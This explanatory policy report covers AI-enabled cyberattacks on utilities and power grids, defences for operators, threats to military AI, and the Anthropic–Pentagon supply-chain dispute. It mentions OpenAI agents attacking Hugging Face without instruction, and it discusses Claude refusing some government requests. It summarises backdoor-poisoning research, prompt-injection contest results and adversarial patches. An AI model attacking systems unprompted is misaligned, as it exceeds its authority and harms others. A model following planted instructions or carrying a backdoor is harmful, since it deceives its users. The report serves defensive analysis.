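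AISI also tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. These models complete nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure their limits well.

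The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, has run more recent tests on real systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software, including mobile operating systems and databases. But *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model had clear weaknesses against well-protected targets and in running a whole operation. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.

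An AI model that can attack a network on its own doesn't necessarily make its user a good hacker. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested this on 157 people for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences between the two groups were too small to rule out chance. The models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI.

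The trial ended in January 2026, and its models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are well behind those AISI tested in the spring. It also tested people who had help from AI, whereas an AI agent can do the work itself. RAND reached a more worrying conclusion in a companion study of agents, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. One model in that study used another model's earlier break-in, which saved time and money. An operator who cleans up only part of an intrusion may therefore make the next attack faster and cheaper.

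### What a $100 billion blackout would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research institute GovAI, examines one of the worst cases in detail, an AI-enabled attack on the grid that causes $100 billion in damage. It estimates that damage on this scale would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That works out to about $143 per person per day without power.

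GovAI estimates that this scenario would be about 10,000 times as large as the most disruptive cyberattack on a power grid on record, measured by how many people lose power and for how many days. By that measure, the recorded attack would be equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

The damage estimate is uncertain because it depends on which losses it includes and how long the blackout lasts. In an older scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, a similar number of people (93 million) lose power, but the estimated losses are up to $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal.

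GovAI considered two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a failure that spreads through the grid and then prevent operators from restoring power. The main obstacle to both is organisation rather than any single technical problem, because attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens or even hundreds of targets.

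Attacks that must succeed at many sites are hard to carry out. If an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of success at each of 50 sites, it will succeed at all of them about once in 200 tries. With five sites, the chance is 59 percent. Attackers can improve their odds by preparing more sites than they need, but each additional site is another place where someone may notice them and warn the rest.

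GovAI describes attacks that cause $10 billion in damage as "qualitatively easier". That alone doesn't make them more likely, since an attacker also needs a reason to carry one out. States able to cut off power to 100 million Americans have a strong reason not to do it outside a war, because they would expect retaliation. Smaller attacks carry less of that risk. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a capable attacker cuts off about a million customers, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses while staying below the level that would clearly justify retaliation. In another, a ransomware gang of about ten people hopes for an average payment of $1 million, which doesn't require a national blackout.

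Even a "smaller" attack causing $10 billion in damage would, at GovAI's cost per person, leave 10 million people without power for a week, making it about 1,000 times more disruptive than the record. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) considers any large cyberattack on the grid extremely difficult to carry out.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose worse risks in other fields, and governments would have had to act long before. This is a good argument for a lower damage threshold. It is less reassuring about the future, because developers are trying to get AI agents to organise work on many targets at once.

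### Does AI change the danger or only the speed?

Dragos and the Center for AI Safety, a US research group, disagree about how alarmed people should be. The center argues that AI lets more people launch attacks, and that a future system able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a new superweapon comparable to nuclear weapons. Dragos says it has not seen this ability in real attacks on industrial systems, and that some public discussion has amplified fear and hype. Both could be right, since the center is mostly describing what AI might do in the future and Dragos is mostly describing what it does now.

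AI can help attackers break into many more utilities just by making them faster, even if they use only default passwords and exposed controllers and learn nothing new about the equipment. For example, if 200 utilities were exposed, and each month attackers broke into five while operators secured ten, attackers would break into about 67 before the rest were secured. If AI made the attackers ten times faster, they would break into about 167, two and a half times as many. To bring that number back down to 67, operators would have to secure 100 utilities a month instead of ten.

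The same arithmetic supports the sceptics' advice, because if operators secure all 200 utilities before the attackers start, the attackers gain nothing from those openings by working ten times faster. Axios' *The Big One* (2026), based on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, likewise suggests that AI could turn manageable break-ins into large crises just by scaling up the tools attackers already have.

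Most evidence that AI does more than speed up old methods comes from tests. GPT-5.6 Sol could find previously unknown flaws in real software, and basic security doesn't fully protect against such flaws. Completing AISI's industrial simulation also takes more than guessing a password. Outside the tests, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to.

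So far, the known attacks on essential services fit the sceptics' view better. In Monterrey, AI found the way to the controls but relied on guessing a password to get in, and the attackers in the Siemens case use flaws the manufacturer already knows about. The sceptics' view would become much harder to defend if a small group with no industrial experience used AI to disrupt several separate, well-protected plants at once. Operators can start now, because the same basic measures come first whichever view is right.

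### Which defences to put in place first

A small water company can't do everything at once, so it should start by taking controllers off the internet, the step that would have stopped the most attacks at the lowest cost. To do this, it first needs a complete list of its equipment, including the connections that contractors use for remote maintenance. The NSA and its partners warn that owners may not realise these connections expose their controllers.

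Strong logins come next. Every controller that supports a password should have one other than the factory default, and anyone connecting from outside should need a second login step, such as a code from a phone. These measures remove the easiest ways in, and AI can't do much to speed up guessing if the password is long and random and the system blocks repeated attempts.

Once an attacker has got in, the best protection is being able to run the plant without its automated controls. Plymouth's staff could operate their equipment by hand, and Braham had a full tower. A plant should also keep clean copies of its controllers' programs offline, so that engineers can compare them with what is running and restore them after an attack. These measures help against any attack, even an unforeseen one, but only if staff practise them.

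Separating the office network from the controls costs more because it may require new equipment and a redesigned network, but it could have kept the Monterrey attacker from finding a login page. Where the office only needs readings from the plant, the utility can install a device that lets data out but nothing in.

Monitoring is worth the money once these basics are in place. Staff can look for controller changes that don't match planned work, or for connections at odd hours. The earlier calculation shows how much this can help against an attacker who needs several attempts. But an alarm at night is useful only if someone is available to respond, and many small utilities could afford that only by sharing a monitoring service.

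Patching is important but slow in industry. Office computers can often install a security update overnight, but a plant first has to check that the update works with its own equipment, and may then have to wait for a planned shutdown. If a plant shuts down every 182 days, an update released at a random time waits 91 days on average. If attackers need 60 days to learn how to exploit the flaw, the plant is exposed for an average of 41 days. If AI cuts the 60 days to two, the average exposure more than doubles, to 89 days. The plant depends on its other defences until the update is installed, which is a good reason to put those defences first.

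AI can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and in August 2026 it introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests from vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused to help with too much of their work.

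Good evidence shows that AI can find flaws. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws in 63 challenges and fixed 43, according to TechInformed. Engineers at AISI spent two weeks using AI to search a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that this took far less time than it otherwise would have, although Anthropic has an interest in the result.

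Finding flaws protects essential services only if operators install the fixes. If AI finds ten times as many flaws in a controller, the manufacturer may be able to combine the fixes into one update, but the plant still has to test it and wait for a shutdown to install it. Attackers can also use a published update to locate the flaws it fixes. Programmes such as Glasswing will therefore help most with software that can be updated quickly, and with new equipment whose flaws the manufacturer can fix before selling it.

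Access is also uneven. Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, most of them multinational companies, according to CSIS's *Who Pays?*. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford the computing costs or the staff, even if they get a comparable model. A town like Braham depends on its suppliers to find flaws in their products, and on its own few employees to install the fixes. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund such work at local utilities, among others. Many of them would do best to spend that money first on an engineer to list their controllers and disconnect any that are exposed to the internet.

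## Protecting military AI from tampering and theft

An enemy can interfere with a military AI system long before anyone uses it in a war. Consider software that finds missile launchers in drone video and a language model that summarises reports for a headquarters. Both are open to attack at each stage from training to use:

| Stage | Attack | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning | The software ignores launchers that carry a certain mark |
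| Assembly | Compromised component | An intruder reads or changes data on the platform |
| Reading images | Deceptive pattern or decoy | The software misses a launcher or marks an inflatable one |
| Reading text | Prompt injection | A summary leaves out an enemy unit |
| Storage and use | Theft of the model or of users' questions | The enemy learns what the software misses or what the staff is planning |

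### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is the hardest kind of data poisoning to find. It links a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a painted symbol, to a wrong response. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it can pass ordinary tests.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a large language model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.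 At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent, a share used in earlier research, would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In these experiments, the trigger made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Armed forces that fine-tune commercial models on their own data could face this attack, although Souly and colleagues say its feasibility in practice is less well studied.

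The experiments have limits. One backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. A backdoor that slightly changed a target list would do more harm and might be harder to train into a model. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and none of them recognised images. The study shows that a huge training set is poor protection against poisoning, but it does not show that anyone has poisoned a military model.

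### Compromised components and the Army memo

An AI platform also contains ordinary software, much of it from outside suppliers. An attacker who gets into one application may reach data across the whole platform without touching the AI model.

The US Army found this kind of weakness in an early prototype of Next-Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its shared-data platform for divisions. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that an enemy might gain lasting access undetected. The Army therefore had to treat the system as "very high risk", according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025).

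Any authorised user of the Army's early NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and no log recorded what they did. The platform also ran outside applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. A memo quoted in Pomerleau's Breaking Defense report, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, blamed an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system".

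Anduril, which led the project, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the assessment had helped sort and reduce the flaws. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Even if all three replies are true, they don't show that the memo was wrong in September. Palantir's reply, for example, doesn't cover the other suppliers' applications.

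These flaws would help someone tamper with AI, because without logs investigators would struggle to find out who had changed a target entry or a set of training images. None of the flaws is specific to AI, and the memo doesn't report a break-in.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that by December 2025, Congress was considering withholding half of NGC2's development funding until it had proof that the system worked. An exercise the following summer gave more specific evidence of progress. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that, according to officials, every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and automatically isolated it. The Army can therefore now see some of what happens on the platform, although an enemy would try to avoid behaving unusually.

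The Army also chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for NGC2 under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). With a single data layer, the Army has to secure only one product, but a flaw in it could affect every unit that uses it.

### Patterns and decoys that fool image recognition

A computer can design a printed pattern that lowers the score image-recognition software gives a truck, though a person would still see a truck.

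*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tests patches meant to stop software from detecting civilian cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. In simulation, the most effective design cut the software's confidence that it saw a car by 86 percent on average. Outdoors, a different design, placed on the roof, worked better. It cut confidence by 66 to 80 percent on a side street, but by only 25 percent in one car-park test.

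A pattern that lowers the detection software's confidence hides a vehicle only if the score falls below the threshold for drawing a box. Suppose the software normally gives a truck a score of 0.9 and draws a box at 0.5 or above. A pattern that cuts the score to 34 percent of its normal value brings it to about 0.31, and the box disappears. One that cuts it to 75 percent brings it to about 0.68, and the analyst still sees the box.

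The test favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the recognition model, which was older and publicly available. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results also cites an earlier study, so the measurements may not be new.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect when they tested printed decals physically, but their test was too small to rule one out. The results were consistent with a success rate of up to 13.3 percent, and their simulation had predicted 12.1 percent. They also compared each pattern with a control of the same size, because anything on a roof can confuse the software. In simulation, the patterns raised the success rate against four object detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control. A plain sheet on the roof might therefore hide a vehicle from such software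 almost as well as a printed pattern.

Decoys fool target-recognition software by giving it false targets to find. Armies used them long before AI. The Allies, for example, set up inflatable tanks in England before the 1944 Normandy landings. Suppose an enemy has 20 launchers and 80 good decoys, and the software marks 90 percent of each as launchers. It marks 18 real launchers and 72 decoys, so only one in five of the marked targets is real. Recognising shapes more accurately doesn't solve the problem, because the decoys have the right shape. A second kind of sensor helps more, because an inflatable launcher gives off no engine heat or radio signals unless the enemy fakes those too.

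It is hard to say how well such tricks would work against military AI in a war. DARPA says nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI remain "largely unknown". An army that fooled its enemy's software would also have good reason to keep it secret.

DARPA has started a programme called SABER to build a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One nine-month stage includes four exercises and tests on unmanned ground vehicles, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests. Much of the evidence is therefore not yet available.

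### Hidden instructions in documents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is given to read as one stream of text. Developers train the model to tell the two apart, but it sometimes fails and follows instructions planted in a document. A headquarters can't avoid this danger by using only trusted documents, because intelligence staff have to study captured papers, intercepted messages and enemy posts on social media.

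The harm from tampering depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes summaries might leave out an enemy unit, and an analyst could catch this by reading the original. An agent that can send files might pass secrets to an outsider.

The best public figures come from contests in which people try to trick AI agents. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute took part in both studies:

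| Study | Systems attacked | Attempts | Successful attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 contest | 22 agents | 1.8 million | More than 60,000 | About 3.3% |
| 2026 study | 13 models | 272,000 | 8,648 | About 3.2% |

The 2025 results come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025), and the others come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The models, tasks and attackers differed, so the similar averages don't show that security stayed the same.

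In the 2026 study, attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need eight for a better-than-even chance against the least resistant model and 139 against the most resistant. Choosing a resistant model is worthwhile, but it doesn't protect against an enemy who can plant hundreds of documents.

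In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the competition's data, reports that attackers hijacked every model at least once and that more capable models weren't consistently safer. An army therefore can't assume that the newest model is the most secure.

The organisers repeated the contest until at least August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The published rates are for earlier models, so they may not hold for those in use now.

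The contests used civilian tasks such as coding and operating a computer. Contestants could also learn from failed attempts, while an enemy who plants a document may never find out whether a headquarters read it.

The Pentagon has published less about its own tests. In January 2025 it announced that a red-team exercise had found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" in medical uses of language models, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that more than 200 clinicians and analysts compared three models on summarising patients' notes and giving medical advice. The total combines security flaws with biases and counts potential problems that still need investigation, so it is not a failure rate.

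### Stealing the model or users' questions

A thief can steal a model by copying its file, or by querying it many times and training an imitation on the outputs. Some attacks can also recover pieces of the training data from a model's outputs, which is serious if the data includes secret photographs or reports.

An enemy could also steal a model from a crashed drone. If a drone that recognises targets with onboard software comes down behind enemy lines, enemy engineers may be able to extract the model unless the drone erases or encrypts it. They could then test camouflage patterns against the model in a workshop until one fools it. Theft could therefore give them the complete knowledge of the model that Woo and Lee assumed in their tests.

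Like supply data, users' questions to an AI system can reveal a military operation, even if a planner asks only about tides, fuel stocks and road widths near one port. Craig Martell, who headed the Pentagon's digital and AI office, compared entering information into a publicly accessible AI tool to "a public release of that information".

### Do commercial models increase the risk?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), which includes Martell's warning, makes the most detailed security case against commercial models in military systems. Its argument starts from traceability, the requirement that developers of military systems document every part and its origin. Commercial models train on vast amounts of public text that anyone can add to, and many unknown people label the data or rate the models' answers. The buyer can't trace all this, so nobody can guarantee that an enemy hasn't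 tampered with it. Training the model further on military data doesn't fix the problem, because the result is still built on the untraceable original.

They add that an enemy can study a commercial model by using it as an ordinary customer. They conclude that military AI may need to stay separate from commercial models. This issue is different from the legal dispute over whether Claude is a supply-chain risk.

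The contest results support part of this argument. CAISI describes "universal" attacks that worked on several models and tasks, perhaps because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. One hidden instruction could therefore affect a planning tool and an intelligence tool at the same time. Staff who check one against the other would then see both give the same wrong answer.

However, Khlaaf and colleagues go too far in saying that attackers can always build attacks that work on all existing models of this kind. CAISI found that attacks developed against resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

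Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a military-only model would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract data from its answers. An insider could also poison it, since Souly and colleagues needed the same small number of documents to poison a model whatever the size of its training set. Its advantage is that far fewer people could add those documents.

Defenders of commercial models can point to classified networks, isolation and testing as ways to contain the danger. Isolation protects well against theft, as long as the network really is isolated, because a hijacked agent can't send files to an outside address and the supplier's other customers can't see what staff type. But in July 2026 the Department of War's inspector general (2026) warned that if the department didn't scan its network regularly and fix flaws promptly, an intruder could move through it to sensitive mission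 data.

Isolation protects less well against deception, because staff have to bring enemy documents and pictures into the network to analyse them. These can contain a trigger or a hidden instruction, and a false summary does harm even if it never leaves the network.

Testing is weakest against backdoors. If the trigger is ten random letters, trying all of the roughly 141 trillion possibilities at a million per second would take about four and a half years. Testers can look for other signs of tampering, but a clean result can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

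The containment argument is therefore more convincing for a chatbot that drafts letters on an isolated network than for a tool that reads enemy material and influences targeting.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Someone who has to approve a military AI system can ask its supplier and users for five things:

| Ask for | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data and components | Who supplied each part and who could change it | That a trusted source was free of tampering |
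| Tests under attack | Weaknesses that a skilled red team can find | That an enemy won't find others |
| Limits on access | Who can read data, change it or give an agent new powers | That an authorised user is honest or hasn't lost a password |
| Logs | What people and agents opened, changed and sent | Why a model gave a wrong answer |
| A manual fallback | That staff can work without the system | That they will notice when to stop trusting it |

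The supplier of a commercial model may be unable to say where all of its training data came from. A reviewer can still ask where any fine-tuning data came from, since that set is much smaller, and should also ask who labelled it.

Test results should include the number of attempted attacks as well as the number that succeeded. If a red team fails 300 times in a row, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, which may be enough for an enemy who can try hundreds of times. The red team should also invent new attacks for each system, because a model that resists known attacks may fail against new ones, as CAISI found in earlier experiments. The team should repeat the tests after every major update to the model.

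Limits on access reduce the damage when those tests miss something. An agent that summarises enemy documents doesn't need permission to send files or edit target entries. The system should enforce this limit outside the model, because an attacker can try to override a written instruction not to send files.

Logs should go to a separate computer that the AI system and its ordinary users can't alter. According to Department of Defense test guidance, a system should not only keep records but also detect anomalies caused by cyber events, help determine their cause and recover from the loss of critical functions.

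Soldiers testing NGC2 in 2026 kept whiteboard maps as a backup, partly because they were still learning to use their tablets. Some also lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed. In an outage, staff know to switch to the whiteboard because they can see that the screen has stopped working. Tampering may leave the screen working normally, so they also need to compare it regularly with a source the system doesn't control, such as a radio report from the unit on the ground.

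## Setting limits through contracts, policy and law

Tests and logs can show how a military AI system behaves, but someone still has to decide what the armed forces may use it for. Five kinds of actor can set limits, and each has trouble enforcing them:

| Who | Main powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Refuse to sell, restrict uses by contract, train the model to refuse tasks | Usually can't see what forces do with the model on a secret network |
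| Defence ministry | Give orders, set policy, choose suppliers | Can loosen or waive its own rules |
| Legislature | Ban a use, withhold money, demand reports | Depends on the ministry for information |
| Courts | Block unlawful acts | Need someone to sue, and often defer to the government on national security |
| Other states | Negotiate treaties, withhold intelligence or bases | Can't force a state to join a treaty |

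The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested the first two and the courts.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

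The Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

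The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who had the right to rule out these uses.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while the second implies that the government needs it.

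On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told defence contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. In early March, he issued formal designations under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

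Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment behind the designation. On 4 March, two days after completing the assessment, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might be tampered with, but they define the risk differently:

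| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add a malicious function or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add a malicious function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

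Lin ruled that the first law covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond first. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, because the risk assessment came from Michael instead of its intelligence under secretary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

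The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

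Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law requires hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

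The two readings of the laws can both be right, because the laws are worded differently. The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the negotiations. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published its views on AI safety, which suggests those views weren't the problem. Lin pointed to Michael's email after the designation, which suggests the security threat wasn't the real reason for it.

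The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. It is less clear whether a contractor may keep a payroll program that contains Claude if the same staff also work on defence contracts. According to National Law Review, some contractors will probably drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

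On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches "every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

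In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the panel's ruling may not be final.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse lawful uses?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander must know in advance whether a system will work. If a model refuses a task in the middle of an operation, soldiers may die before anyone can replace it. Katsas called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Voters can also remove a president who misuses military power, but not a company's chief executive.

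Supporters of the Pentagon add that a supplier doesn't need bad intentions to be a risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

There is some evidence for this concern. Claude had refused some requests from government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that account is right, it is the strongest evidence for the Pentagon's position, because an officer facing an attack can't wait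 for a company's approval.

Anthropic's best argument is that a product may not be reliable enough for every lawful use. No law sets a maximum error rate for a language model that helps choose targets, so "all lawful uses" may include uses for which the model fails too often. The developer has tested the model and may know its weaknesses better than the buyer does. Like other manufacturers, it can refuse to sell its product for a use the product is unsuited to, even if no law forbids that use.

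Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions. He says the two limits concern "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon cites an Anthropic executive who questioned the use of Claude in one military operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court record shows no attempt to stop it.

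Much depends on how a supplier enforces a limit:

| Method | Can it stop a task during an operation? | Could Anthropic do this to the Pentagon? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | No, the supplier can only complain or sue afterwards | Yes |
| Refusal trained into the model | Yes, if the model treats the task as forbidden | The courts disagree |
| Remote shutdown or alteration | Yes | No, according to undisputed evidence before Lin |

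Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot change a model or switch it off after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate a delivered model, but that the D.C. Circuit considered the company's control over training and future updates sufficient. Lin described the two limits as purely contractual, but Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce them through training.

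An update to Claude can introduce new refusals, but updates aren't automatic. Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before they approve it. These tests can catch many refusals, but not every one that might appear in an unusual situation.

Excluding Anthropic doesn't remove this risk, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Neomi Rao also called Claude a "black box" when the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her concern is reasonable, but it supports testing all models rather than removing one.

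A contract could address most of the concerns on both sides. The supplier would give up any ability to interfere after delivery and disclose every refusal it has deliberately trained into the model. The supplier could still exclude uses for which its tests show the model is unreliable, and the Pentagon could buy another product for those. This wouldn't settle the surveillance question, on which Anthropic objects both on principle and because Claude might fail.

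### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It published part of the contract, which permits use for all lawful purposes, but said it had kept three limits of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores.

OpenAI's agreement differs from what Anthropic wanted in two ways. First, its weapons limit applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it mostly repeats existing government rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later policy changes would not widen the permitted uses. Second, the agreement also relies on technical control, with OpenAI running the models in the cloud, using its own safety software and involving cleared employees.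 A few days later, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his employees. He had an obvious interest in criticising a rival that had just taken the business. Still, outsiders can't check whether the safeguards work, and the word "intentional" could allow surveillance that collects Americans' data as a by-product.

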